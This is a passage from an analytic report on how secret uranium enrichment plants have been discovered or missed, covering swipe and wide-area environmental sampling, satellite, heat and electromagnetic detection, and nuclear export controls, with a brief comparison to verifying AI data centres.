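Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, was discovered fairly quickly. Khan left Europe with Urenco's designs in 1975, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and work at Kahuta began in about 1976. Officials and journalists learned of the project in 1978 and 1979 through Pakistan's orders for specialised equipment in Europe. The CIA's 1983 memorandum nevertheless groups Pakistan with Argentina as a country that had long kept its efforts to acquire the technology secret.

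The United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in April 1979, before Kahuta was finished. It restored the aid after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when it wanted Pakistan's help, and Pakistan went on to produce uranium for weapons. Other governments had learned of the plant early enough to respond, but they did not stop the programme.

Iran's centrifuge programme stayed secret for much longer than its first large plant did. Wood and colleagues report that Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints and components in 1987. It had been working in secret for more than 15 years by February 2003, when it confirmed that it was building two centrifuge plants at Natanz. Construction had begun there in about 2001. An Iranian exile group revealed the site in August 2002, and outside analysts soon found it in commercial satellite images. IAEA inspectors who then visited discovered undeclared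 experiments and traces of highly enriched uranium. Iran did not report producing even minute quantities of low-enriched uranium in its first complete cascade at Natanz until April 2006.

Fordow was a smaller plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed the location and said their intelligence services had been watching it for some time. Iran said work began in 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images of construction in 2006 and of earlier activity at the site. Iran probably sent the letter because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. The governments have never fully explained how they found Fordow, so we don't know how much they relied on informants and how much on satellites. They exposed the plant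 about two years before it began enriching uranium.

Reports in 2002 said that North Korea was developing centrifuges with Khan's help, but Wood and colleagues wrote in 2008 that no evidence of an enrichment plant had emerged. In November 2010 North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and other American visitors to a hall full of centrifuges at Yongbyon. They said that construction had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors. Satellites had photographed Yongbyon for decades and their images showed the building, but outsiders did not publicly identify it as an enrichment plant until the visit.

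The speed of the project made many experts suspect that North Korea had already built and tested centrifuges somewhere else. In 2018, American researchers and journalists identified a possible location at Kangson, on the outskirts of Pyongyang, where construction dated from the early 2000s. US intelligence had reportedly known about it for years. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, argued in 2020 that the site looked more like a workshop for making centrifuge parts than an enrichment plant. The evidence for enrichment grew stronger in 2024, when North Korea published photographs of Kim Jong Un in a centrifuge hall and the IAEA found that they matched the structure of a new annex at Kangson. If the site has enriched uranium since the early 2000s, it did so for about 15 years before the public heard of it.

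### The plant at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran declared a further plant to the agency, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The 12-day Israeli and American campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants.

Seventeen months later, the IAEA still had not seen Iran's new enrichment plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report that the agency sent to its member states on 13 November 2026. The IAEA wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location, its safeguards status, or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a tunnel network at Isfahan, which was among the targets of the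 bombing, but a senior diplomat said its whereabouts and condition remained unknown. Iran has not allowed inspectors back into any of the bombed facilities. According to CNA (2026), which carried the same story, it has not let them see the new plant's design plans either.

The plant could therefore be anything from an empty hall to a working facility, or it could have been destroyed. American and Israeli agencies may know more than they have told the IAEA. The IAEA knows the plant's name and approximate location, and several governments watch the country closely, but the IAEA cannot account for the plant without access. With a one-day visit in June 2025, inspectors would have learned the exact location and had a first look inside, but they would still not know what happened there afterwards.

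### What gave the plants away

Human sources supplied the decisive lead in three of the ten cases: the Novouralsk diffusion plant, Tarmiya and Natanz. Purchases exposed Kahuta. Their own governments disclosed Pilcaniyeu, Yongbyon and the Isfahan plant. Intelligence agencies had identified Fordow and apparently Kangson before the public knew of them, but their methods remain largely secret. Nobody has documented how the West discovered the Soviet switch to centrifuges.

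Visible construction and satellite images were useful mostly once someone had a reason to look. They helped analysts confirm the exile group's information about Natanz and locate Kangson, and they may have played a larger role at Fordow. Images are good for showing that a building exists and when work on it began, but they were much less useful for determining what went on inside at Tarmiya, Yongbyon and Novouralsk.

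The time these projects stayed secret varies widely. Kahuta and Fordow became public within about two or three years of the start of work, and Natanz within one or two. Pilcaniyeu took more than five years, Kangson about 15, and the Soviet centrifuges over 30 by Sinev's account. But for a secret weapons programme, the important deadline for discovery is when it has produced enough uranium for a bomb. Outsiders learned of Kahuta, Natanz and Fordow before then. Iraq's programme also came to light when Tarmiya had produced far too little for a weapon, but only because Iraq had lost a war.

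The largest diffusion plants were reliably visible. The United States found all of the Soviet Union's, despite closed cities and a ban on overflights. Pilcaniyeu shows that a small plant in its early stages could go undetected. Tarmiya used a different enrichment method, but it is evidence that heavy electricity use does not expose a facility if nobody is looking for that kind.

Centrifuge plants can be detected, though Kemp reasonably calls detecting a secret centrifuge programme "enormously difficult". Wood and colleagues ruled out only finding an unknown plant from its heat or escaping gas, and none of the known cases contradicts them. But a government that builds such a plant also has to buy equipment, employ people who may talk, and put up or dig out a building. These activities exposed Kahuta and Natanz. They leave fewer traces as a country learns to make its own equipment and trains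 its own staff, so Kahuta's early discovery may be a poor guide to a programme that no longer needs foreign suppliers.

### Plants missing from the record

The table includes only plants that have come to light or at least come under suspicion. Because of this selection effect, it can't be used to calculate what share of secret plants outsiders find. The table would look the same if another ten plants had stayed hidden.

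The delays have the same problem. Suppose two secret plants were started in 2020, and one was discovered after two years while the other will be discovered after 15. Only the first would be in the table today. The true delays are therefore probably longer than the record suggests, especially for plants begun in recent decades.

The tally of clues is also skewed because some sources are easier to publicise than others. Exile groups hold press conferences and illegal exports can end up in court, but governments rarely reveal what their satellites and other sensors can do, so sensors may have contributed more than the public record shows. Agencies also search some countries harder than others. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a civil nuclear programme makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to be detected, partly because governments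 have set up policies to prevent civil programmes from leading to weapons. Argentina fits that argument poorly. It had power reactors, foreign suppliers and a known interest in enrichment, yet its enrichment plant still came as a surprise. But one exception does not disprove a general tendency, and a country that attracts less suspicion might find secrecy easier.

A partial remedy is to look at plants that became known for reasons unrelated to detection. Argentina and North Korea chose to reveal theirs, and defeat in war forced Iraq to let inspectors in. Outsiders had not publicly identified any of these plants beforehand. The two announcements are a biased sample, because a government can reveal only a plant that others have not already found. Iraq is a better test, since inspectors gained access to sites across the country whether or not anyone had suspected them. They found that intelligence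 agencies had missed most of a large programme in a closely watched country.

The table also leaves out false alarms. In 2002 the US government claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its centrifuge programme, and cited its purchases of aluminium tubes as evidence. This evidence helped to make the case for the invasion in 2003, but American investigators later found no such programme and concluded that the tubes were for rockets. Purchases had correctly pointed to Kahuta, but in Iraq the same kind of evidence was misleading.

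There is some reason to think that few large plants remain undiscovered. A weapons programme may eventually lead to a nuclear test, and no country in recent decades has tested a bomb made with uranium from a plant that nobody had suspected. But the lack of such tests is weak evidence about states that build weapons without testing them. South Africa made six uranium bombs without a nuclear test and dismantled them before it admitted in 1993 that they had existed. Other governments knew about its enrichment plant, but if they had not, no test would have alerted them.

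## Environmental sampling and remote sensing: models and field results

Scientists have studied for decades how escaping gas, heat or electrical noise might reveal a secret enrichment plant, but no plant is publicly known to have been discovered this way. Swipe sampling has been far more successful. Inspectors wipe surfaces inside a building, and laboratories search the dust for uranium. Inspectors have used this method in many countries, but only at sites they can enter. Wide-area environmental sampling means collecting air, soil, water or plant samples across a region to find a nuclear site whose location is unknown. The evidence that it could find enrichment plants comes almost entirely from models.

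### Swipe sampling

No enrichment plant is leak-tight. Escaping uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to form solid particles that settle on floors, walls and equipment. These particles can have any enrichment level the plant has produced, according to *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Highly enriched particles at a plant that is supposed to make only reactor fuel are therefore a clear warning.

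Taking a sample requires little more than a clean cotton cloth and a sealed bag. According to *Environmental Sampling in Iran* (Rauf, 2016), staff at the IAEA's laboratories near Vienna put the cloths in new bags and replace the labels with numbers to keep the samples anonymous. They analyse one set and send two or three others to laboratories picked at random from a network that then had 18 members in nine countries. All the results must match before the IAEA concludes that uranium or plutonium was present or absent.

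A laboratory can measure all the uranium on a cloth together, which is cheaper, or pick out single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. In one particle method that Nuclear Engineering International describes, technicians expose the particles to neutrons in a reactor. The neutrons split some of the uranium-235 atoms, and the fragments leave tracks in a plastic plate that show which particles to select. A mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by weight, then measures the isotopes in each selected particle. The magazine calls this kind of sampling expensive and slow.

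The extra effort can be worthwhile because an average hides rare particles. Suppose a cloth picks up 1,000 particles of natural uranium and one equally large particle enriched to 90 percent. A combined measurement would show 0.80 percent uranium-235 instead of the natural 0.71 percent, a small difference with many possible explanations. Measuring each particle separately would clearly show that one is weapons-grade uranium.

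The method dates from the 1991 inspections of Iraq, when, according to the IAEA, inspectors improvised by wiping items from a damaged nuclear facility with cotton cloths. Samples from Iraq contained uranium with so little uranium-235 that only electromagnetic or laser separation could have produced it. In one sample, the share was 0.06 percent, compared with about 0.3 percent in the waste from a typical commercial plant. The Office of Technology Assessment says these analyses played a key part in disproving Iraq's cover stories.

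The IAEA then ran trials in and around 12 nuclear facilities and introduced swipe sampling in January 1996. Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski count about 2,000 swipes from more than 100 facilities in their review of the first five years, *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards*. Schoeppner, Dabbs and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluating environmental sampling data for Safeguards* that the number of environmental samples has grown steadily since.

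A method this sensitive can also detect uranium that has nothing to do with the site. In Iraq, a scientist from an American laboratory apparently left particles from home at several places, and samples taken there gave false readings. Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, writes that inspectors' clothing has occasionally carried traces from one country to another. Duplicate analyses in several laboratories can catch a laboratory's mistake, but they cannot correct for a particle that was already on the wall for an innocent reason, a problem that became important in Iran.

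### The particles found in Iran in 2003

When Iran acknowledged its centrifuge programme in February 2003, it told the IAEA that it had developed the machines from published information and computer simulations, without testing them on uranium. It also said that a Kalaye Electric Company workshop in Tehran had made centrifuge parts but never handled nuclear material.

Inspectors normally take swipe samples at a new plant before any uranium arrives, to get a baseline. They did this at the pilot plant at Natanz between March and June 2003, and some of the samples contained highly enriched uranium. The particles did not match the material that Iran had declared, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (August 2003). The agency told Iran about them on 11 June, two weeks before Iran fed uranium gas into the plant's first centrifuge,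 so normal operation of the plant could not explain them. In September, the IAEA's board passed a resolution that referred to two types of highly enriched uranium, so the particles probably came from more than one batch.

Iran refused to allow sampling at the Kalaye workshop until August. By then inspectors could see that the building had changed considerably since their first visit in March. Iran said it was converting a storage facility into a laboratory, and the IAEA warned that the work might affect the accuracy of the samples. The swipes still picked up particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declared stock. Rauf argues that no state can be confident of removing every trace of nuclear material from a place where it has used some. Kalaye is consistent with this, but it is one case, and a successful clean-up would leave no evidence against the claim.

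Iran blamed imported centrifuge parts for the contamination. On 21 October it admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye, according to the IAEA's November report of the same title. The tests had used 1.9 kg of imported gas that Iran had earlier said might have leaked from its containers. The swipes helped bring about this admission, but Iran was also under other pressure. Centrifuge experts working for the IAEA had judged that nobody could have developed the machines at Natanz without testing them on uranium gas, and the agency's board had given Iran until the end of October to cooperate fully.

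At least some of the highly enriched particles now seem unlikely to have come from secret enrichment by Iran, the most alarming explanation. Iran said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 percent with centrifuges. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, later called it plausible that the highly enriched contamination had not come from enrichment by Iran at the sampled sites. Nuclear Engineering International reported that some of the contaminated equipment had come from Pakistan. Isotopes can show how far a particle was enriched but not in which country, and in early 2006 the IAEA was still investigating the source of the low-enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones. Swipe sampling had revealed a serious problem with Iran's declaration within a few months, but more than two years of further work had not fully explained it.

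Particles also provide little information about how much material was enriched. In January 2023 inspectors took samples at Fordow, where Iran had declared enrichment to 60 percent, and found particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent. Iran said that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Either a brief fluctuation or a deliberate production run could leave such particles, so inspectors needed other evidence to determine which had occurred.

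The IAEA still relies on swipe sampling where it has access. In June 2025 its board found a breach of safeguards involving undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations (IAEA, 2026), and swipes had picked up uranium particles at some of them. Inspectors still cannot take swipes at the enrichment plants damaged in the bombing that followed. An inspector of AI data centres would have no equivalent method even with full access, because computing leaves no residue that shows what the chips were used for.

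### Kemp's model of a leaking conversion plant

An inspectorate could find an unknown plant by sampling the air only if gas leaked and formed particles, the wind carried some of them to a sampling station, and a laboratory recognised them among ordinary dust.

Centrifuge plants leak very little. Most of their pipes operate below atmospheric pressure, so a faulty seal lets air in and hardly any gas out. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, therefore proposed looking instead for the conversion plants that make uranium hexafluoride for the centrifuges. These leak more, because their pipes carry the gas above atmospheric pressure. If the IAEA monitors all the declared conversion plants in a country and knows about all its imports of the gas, a secret enrichment programme has to buy the gas on the black market or make it in a hidden conversion plant. Finding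 such a plant would strongly suggest that there was a hidden enrichment plant too.

When the gas escapes, it reacts with water vapour:

UF₆ + 2H₂O → UO₂F₂ + 4HF

The hydrogen fluoride (HF) soon reacts with whatever it touches. Uranyl fluoride (UO₂F₂) is a stable solid that drifts through the air as fine particles, and its only known source is the nuclear industry. The uranium in it has not yet been enriched, so it has the same mix of isotopes as the uranium in ordinary soil. Isotopic analysis, which makes swipe sampling so powerful, would therefore not help, and a laboratory would have to identify the molecule itself.

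Kemp estimated the leak from the losses of one American conversion plant of the 1960s, which released about 0.24 grams of uranium to the air for every kilogram it processed. The model plant supplies enough gas for one weapon's worth of uranium a year. Kemp assumed that its owner was short of enrichment capacity and would compensate by using more natural uranium, about 12.5 tonnes a year, which is roughly twice the amount in this report's earlier calculation. The estimated leak is 3.8 kg of uranium hexafluoride a year, or about 10 grams a day.

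A weather model then simulated the particles spreading over flat country from an airport in Texas, using real wind data from January 2003. Between 200 and 400 km away, the simulated air contained 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ micrograms of uranyl fluoride per cubic metre. The upper figure is a tenth of a trillionth of a gram.

The detection limit depends on how much other dust a filter collects. City air typically contains about 100 micrograms of dust per cubic metre, so at a concentration of 10⁻⁷ micrograms per cubic metre, uranyl fluoride makes up one part in a billion of the dust. Kemp found this share at distances of about 200 to 300 km. Many methods of analysing air samples can detect some substances at one part per billion, but Kemp could not identify one that would certainly work for uranyl fluoride at that dilution.

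If a pump draws 1,000 cubic metres of city air through a filter, the filter collects a tenth of a gram of dust, including a tenth of a billionth of a gram of leaked uranyl fluoride. If the dust contains as much uranium as average rock, about 1.7 parts per million, the filter holds about 2,000 times more natural uranium than leaked uranium, so a laboratory that measured only total uranium would see no meaningful difference from the leak.

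The distance of 200 to 300 km is also optimistic in some respects. Kemp showed results from relatively good conditions, and about 70 percent of the simulated results were less favourable. When Kemp assumed that particles settled out of the air ten times faster, the highest concentrations between 200 and 400 km fell about tenfold. Desert air can contain ten times as much dust as city air, which would make the same leak ten times harder to detect, while clean country air would make it easier. A plant that leaked a tenth as much gas would produce a tenth of the concentration everywhere.

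An accident would be far easier to detect. Kemp modelled a 200 kg spill and found concentrations at least 10,000 times higher than those from routine leaks, at distances of 400 to 800 km. But serious accidents are too rare to rely on. Kemp scaled down from the record of a large American plant and calculated that smaller spills would happen about once in 600 years. The true rate is very uncertain, because an inexperienced crew would probably have spills more often and most American conversion plants have had a gas cylinder accident of some kind.

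Kemp set three conditions for detecting routine leaks: the assumed leak must be realistic, other conversion plants in the region must not produce confusing traces, and someone must develop a sensitive enough test. Ten years later, Kemp was still hoping to build the detector and, in an interview with MIT News, imagined solar-powered boxes around a country, each with a small fan blowing air over a sensor. After an alarm, analysts would use weather data to trace the particles back, ideally to a few buildings that inspectors could ask to enter. Kemp said the necessary sensitivity was "exceedingly high".

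### The cost of searching a whole region

If each station could reliably detect a leak 200 km away, 13 of them would cover an area the size of Iran. The real number would be much higher, because a leak forms a plume that follows the wind and can miss a nearby station. The Office of Technology Assessment expected effective air monitoring to require a great many stations collecting samples frequently over long periods. Laboratories would also have to screen every sample, most of which would contain nothing of interest.

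Kuhn and colleagues summarise an IAEA study, completed in 1999 with the support of several member states, that considered regions of hundreds of thousands of square kilometres and secret plants that each made about one weapon's worth of material a year. The study concluded that air samples offered the best chance of detection per sample, but that a sampling network could be expensive even under the best conditions. Its results depended heavily on assumed leak rates and background levels, and the participants recommended a small field trial to check these assumptions.

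American laboratories reached similar conclusions. *Screening of Potential Sites for Undeclared Nuclear Facilities* (2001), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, warned that monitoring large areas might require many sampling sites and "exorbitant costs". Planners could save money by concentrating on places that seem most able to support a secret plant. But Habib (2007) objects in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* that selective coverage can leave gaps in a region that an inspectorate claims to have searched. The saving also depends on guessing correctly what a secret plant needs, and small centrifuge plants need much less than diffusion plants did.

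Wogman, Wigmosta and colleagues (2001) point out in *Wide-Area Aquatic Sampling and Analysis for the Detection of Nuclear Proliferation* that sampling rivers is cheaper than sampling air. Rivers carry material from a large area past a single point, and inspectors can follow a positive result upstream. The method works less well in dry places, where there may be too little rain to wash particles into the water.

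In Iraq in the 1990s, the IAEA sampled water, sediment, plants and animals at 50 river stations every two years. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this very likely to reveal any significant production of plutonium. That confidence does not extend to centrifuge plants, which handle only uranium and release very little of it. Extracting plutonium from reactor fuel, by contrast, releases a distinctive mixture of radioactive substances, including gases that are difficult to trap. Iraq was also an unusual case because inspectors had access to the whole country. Apart from this programme, the IAEA had left long-range monitoring largely unexamined, according to *Wide-area monitoring to detect undeclared nuclear facilities*, a technical paper written for the agency.

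There is less field evidence for air sampling. In the IAEA's trials of the 1990s, laboratories could sometimes detect a nuclear facility's activities from samples taken several kilometres away. This is encouraging, but the samplers knew where the facility was, and the distances were much shorter than the hundreds of kilometres in Kemp's model. When Kuhn and colleagues wrote in 2001, the IAEA had started an air-sampling trial near a plant that reprocessed reactor fuel but did not yet have complete results. It had planned a trial near an enrichment plant but not started it.

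Fifteen years after that review, Kemp assessed the field in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) and found that nobody had deployed a robust detection system. The reasons included high costs, inadequate detectors and uncertainty about how large the signals would be. Kemp thought more research could improve the prospects, but concluded that long-term verification would have to rely on other methods because countermeasures were possible.

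### Why the IAEA cannot yet use wide-area sampling

Under Article 9 of the model Additional Protocol, a state must give the IAEA access to take samples across a region, but only after the IAEA's board has approved the technique and the procedures for using it, and the agency has consulted the state. The IAEA does not need such a decision from the board to take swipes during a visit to a particular location.

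The board has apparently never approved wide-area sampling. *A Concept for the Affordable and Rapid Deployment of a WAES Capability* (2024), a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, still described it as a future measure that needed the board's consent. The presentation noted that most past assessments had found wide-area sampling very costly, and proposed a laboratory in a lorry trailer that could collect and analyse samples along roads. This might make a survey cheaper, but a mobile laboratory can sample only one place at a time and could miss a short release elsewhere.

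MIT News says the protocol permits the sensors Kemp wants to build, but it omits this condition. Governments have treated wide-area sampling as a sensitive matter. A U.S. law passed in 2006 requires notice to Congress if the board approves such sampling. The notice must cover whether inspectors could use it in the United States and how well the approved methods could detect nuclear activities.

Even with approval, the right would apply only where a state had accepted the protocol. In 2023 the protocol was in force in 136 of the 181 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Iran signed its protocol in 2003 but has never ratified it, and North Korea has none.

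### Satellite images and heat

Satellites can search a country without its permission, which gives them a large advantage over air samplers. They are also useful at known enrichment plants. Habib notes that images with one-metre resolution show the production areas at Kahuta in Pakistan, so analysts can use them to estimate the scale of enrichment.

Finding an unknown plant is much harder. Habib assumes that a centrifuge plant making one weapon's worth of uranium a year would occupy about 500 square metres. A building of that size is easy to see in a satellite image with one-metre resolution, but an industrial country has a vast number of such buildings, and Kemp writes that centrifuge plants have no features that distinguish them from other industrial sites. Analysts needed an exile group's tip at Natanz and North Korea's own photographs at Kangson. The IAEA has not determined exactly where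 Iran's Isfahan plant is from satellite images alone.

Heat could in principle reveal activity inside a building. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that satellites might detect the large amounts of waste heat from diffusion and electromagnetic plants, and that a plant might measurably warm a river it used for cooling. It also judged that infrared sensors could detect a small plutonium reactor, which releases about 30 megawatts (MW) of heat. Habib puts the power use of a small centrifuge plant at about 200 kilowatts (kW), 150 times less than the reactor's heat output. The earlier calculation, based on more efficient machines, gave only 30 to 60 kW.

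Spread over 500 square metres, 200 kW is 400 watts per square metre. Wood and colleagues gave 160 watts for a typical centrifuge plant. Both figures are modest compared with strong midday sunlight, which delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre to a roof and warms it by an amount that varies with the weather and the roof's colour. Thermal satellite images are also less detailed than photographs. Landsat 8, which Dill used to examine China's diffusion plant at Jinkouhe, measures heat in squares about 100 metres across. A 500-square-metre plant would fill only a twentieth of one square, so its heat would blend with that of its surroundings. A sharper camera could separate the two, but many bakeries, laundries and workshops would look just as warm. The field evidence, from Jinkouhe and possibly Yongbyon, comes from sites that observers already knew.

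### Electromagnetic emissions from centrifuge motors

Centrifuges need electric motors, and the alternating current in a motor produces an alternating magnetic field. Habib calculated how far away a sensitive magnetometer could detect the combined field of all the motors in a plant. For a plant making one weapon's worth of uranium a year, the range was 1 to 2.1 km, depending on background noise. For plants from a tenth of that size to ten times that size, it was about 0.65 to 3.1 km.

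Size makes so little difference because the field weakens with the cube of distance, so it is only an eighth as strong twice as far from the plant. The motors also do not run exactly in step, so their fields partly cancel and the total grows only with the square root of their number. Ten times as many motors produce a field about 3.2 times as strong, which a sensor can detect about 1.5 times as far away. Unlike heat or power use, the field therefore makes a smaller plant almost as easy to detect as a large one, though neither is detectable from far away.

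These distances come from a model that Habib tested on the motor of a small computer fan, not on a centrifuge, with readings up to 28 centimetres away. The measured field fell with distance to the power of 2.9, very close to the predicted 3. Applying the model at 2 km means extending it to a distance about 7,000 times greater and to a different kind of motor, whose properties Habib had to infer from published information.

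Background noise could also be stronger than Habib assumed. The calculation includes natural noise, mostly from lightning, as measured in Colorado and California away from power lines and factories. A centrifuge plant in an industrial district would be surrounded by other electrical equipment. Habib suggests that longer measurements and better filters could extend the range. But Habib also assumes bare motors, and an ordinary metal casing could reduce the range to a few hundred metres or less.

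A country-wide network would be impractical, because covering Iran would take about 120,000 magnetometers even with a range of 2.1 km. The method could be more useful for checking a building that a satellite image or an informant had already singled out, if someone could place a sensor nearby. The Office of Technology Assessment identified two other signals that might help in such a case: the equipment that powers centrifuges sends a distinctive disturbance back into the electricity supply, and the centrifuges make a recognisable sound under some conditions.

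## Trade records and export controls on centrifuge parts

A centrifuge plant is hard to detect once it is running, but its owner has to obtain the machines first. Buying parts, materials or tools abroad leaves orders, payments and shipping records, and sometimes a supplier wonders what the customer is making. Export controls let a government block such a sale and also alert it to suspicious orders. Export controls became more important as enrichment plants shrank and buildings and power lines stopped being reliable clues, but they work only if the country needs something from abroad.

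### From secrecy to lists of equipment

The United States first tried to control centrifuge research itself. In 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter and John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, led an effort to persuade Western European allies to put new work under secrecy and export controls. McCone knew this might fail but thought it "worth trying", according to the National Security Archive. In a chapter of Henry Sokolski's edited book *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), Kemp recounts that every Western programme complied, but too late, because the US government had already released Zippe's reports on the Soviet design. Within a decade, nine countries had successful centrifuge programmes.

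Controls on equipment grew out of the NPT. Article III.2 forbids members to supply other countries with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using fissile material unless IAEA safeguards cover that material. The treaty does not define the quoted phrase, so 15 supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what it covered (Zangger Committee, 2026). They called the result a "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards.

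Britain wanted to keep this list as short as possible. According to *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023), an archive's summary of a 1979 British file, the list included complete reactors and parts that were easy to identify and essential to a reactor, but not the main coolant pumps. A short list is easier for exporters and customs officers to apply, but it leaves out ordinary-looking equipment, and that omission matters more for centrifuges than for reactors.

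The committee added a few items of enrichment equipment in December 1978 and much more detail on centrifuges in February 1984. Zangger had suggested that the countries concerned first agree on a centrifuge list among themselves, according to *Page 32 from FCO 96_1386* (2023), a summary of a British record of a meeting in Berne. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all wrote to the IAEA about the new list on 24 January 1984, giving "considerable changes in nuclear technology" as the reason for it. This was about 27 years after the Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant and more than eight years after Khan left Europe.

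The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with meetings of seven governments in London in 1975. The usual explanation is that India's 1974 nuclear test had shown how a country could misuse peaceful nuclear trade. Myron Kratzer, then a senior American official, told Kemp that Brazil's nuclear programme was the bigger reason and that the Indian test mainly sped up a discussion already under way. The group published its own trigger list in 1978 and was then inactive until 1991, according to its *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

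Iraq bought industrial goods that the trigger lists did not cover and used them to make listed equipment for itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's history describes this case but identifies the country only as a member of the NPT. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* recounts that Western companies also supplied components for Iraq's centrifuges. In 1992 the group therefore adopted a second list, for dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. At the same meeting, its members agreed to supply trigger-list items to countries without nuclear weapons only if those countries accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

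### How licensing works

A company that wants to export a listed item must apply to its own government for a licence. For trigger-list equipment, the buyer's government must give formal assurances about how it will use the item and get consent before passing sensitive equipment to a third country. For dual-use items, officials consider who the real user is, whether the stated purpose makes sense and whether the item could end up in an unsafeguarded nuclear programme. A government that refuses to license a dual-use item notifies the other members, who have agreed not to approve the sale without consulting it first. This is meant to stop a buyer refused in one country from getting the item in another.

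The Nuclear Suppliers Group reports that its members have refused few requests from NPT countries, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. This is some evidence that the controls obstruct little ordinary trade. The number of refusals is a poor measure of how many purchases for weapons programmes the controls prevent, because a buyer who expects a refusal has little reason to apply openly.

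No list can include everything a weapons programme might use, so in 2004 the group added a "catch-all" rule, under which members should make sure their laws can control unlisted goods that may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. In the same year, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 made domestic export controls a legal duty for every country.

Kemp points out that catch-all rules do little against a programme that nobody has detected, because an official can stop the sale of an ordinary machine tool only if there is already some reason to suspect the buyer. Suppliers may also not realise that an uncontrolled product needs a licence for one particular customer. If governments disagree about whether a country wants weapons, it can buy from those that trust it.

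### How purchases become intelligence

A single purchase of most dual-use goods reveals little, because most buyers are ordinary factories. *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013) recommends that governments keep watch lists of key goods and look for suspicious combinations. It also recommends that companies report odd enquiries, since a government may have intelligence about the customer that the company lacks. Officials can then block the sale, follow the goods or set up a sting.

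A combination of purchases is more informative than any single one. Suppose that one engineering firm in ten buys each of four items in a given year, and that the purchases are independent. Only one firm in 10,000 would then buy all four, so an analyst watching 10,000 innocent firms would expect one false match. False matches are probably more common than this, because the purchases are not independent. A firm that does precision work for another industry may need several of the same tools as a centrifuge workshop. A match justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that anyone is building centrifuges, as the mistaken American claims about Iraq's aluminium tubes showed.

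The records also help only if someone connects them. Iraq bought centrifuge components from Western companies in the 1980s, but according to Kemp, outsiders did not learn of its centrifuge programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. Purchases revealed Kahuta while it was still under construction, and the same kind of evidence was probably available for Iraq. Either nobody connected the Iraqi sales or those who noticed them did not act.

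Trade records are better evidence of a government's interest in centrifuges than of where it will put them or whether they work, so analysts who read the records correctly may still not find a plant. Kemp infers from newspaper reports that foreign agencies had detected Iran's centrifuge programme before January 1991, more than 11 years before an exile group revealed the plant at Natanz. North Korea bought several centrifuge-related materials, and its officials visited Pakistan, but analysts could not confirm that this was more than curiosity.

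### The lists and their enforcement in 2026

Governments have revised all three lists many times since Iraq exposed their gaps. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made 54 changes in a single review that it finished in 2013.

| List | What it covers | Centrifuge-related milestones | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee trigger list | Nuclear material and equipment specially made for nuclear use | First enrichment equipment in 1978, centrifuge detail in 1984 | 39 member states; last amended November 2025 |
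| Nuclear Suppliers Group trigger list | Much the same items, plus related technology and software | Published in 1978; safeguards on all nuclear activities required from 1992 | 48 member governments; new version published April 2026 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group dual-use list | Industrial goods that could also help a nuclear weapons programme | Adopted in 1992 after the discoveries in Iraq | Same 48 governments; new version published April 2026 |

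New controls take effect at different times in different countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) announces changes on its website every year, but the IAEA officially publishes them only every three years, and each government chooses which to wait for. The IAEA versions published on 21 April 2026 covered decisions from 2023, 2024 and 2025, so a government that waited for them could have been almost three years behind those that acted on the website announcements for some items. National law can add more delay. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export regulations revised to reflect nuclear group changes* describes a single American rule that implemented changes the group had agreed in June 2019 and June 2022, so the 2019 changes took at least three years to implement.

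The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no secretariat, takes no collective decisions on licences and cannot punish a member that ignores its guidelines. Enforcement is up to national licensing offices, customs services and courts. Acton accuses China of breaking the guidelines with two agreements to supply reactors to Pakistan. The group's licensing and enforcement experts meet to compare practices, but the meetings are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge how many purchases for weapons programmes the system has stopped.

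Security Council resolutions strengthen some of the controls. They prohibit supplying North Korea with anything on the group's lists. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had to seek approval before importing certain dual-use goods, and the group received briefings on this arrangement from 2016 to 2025.

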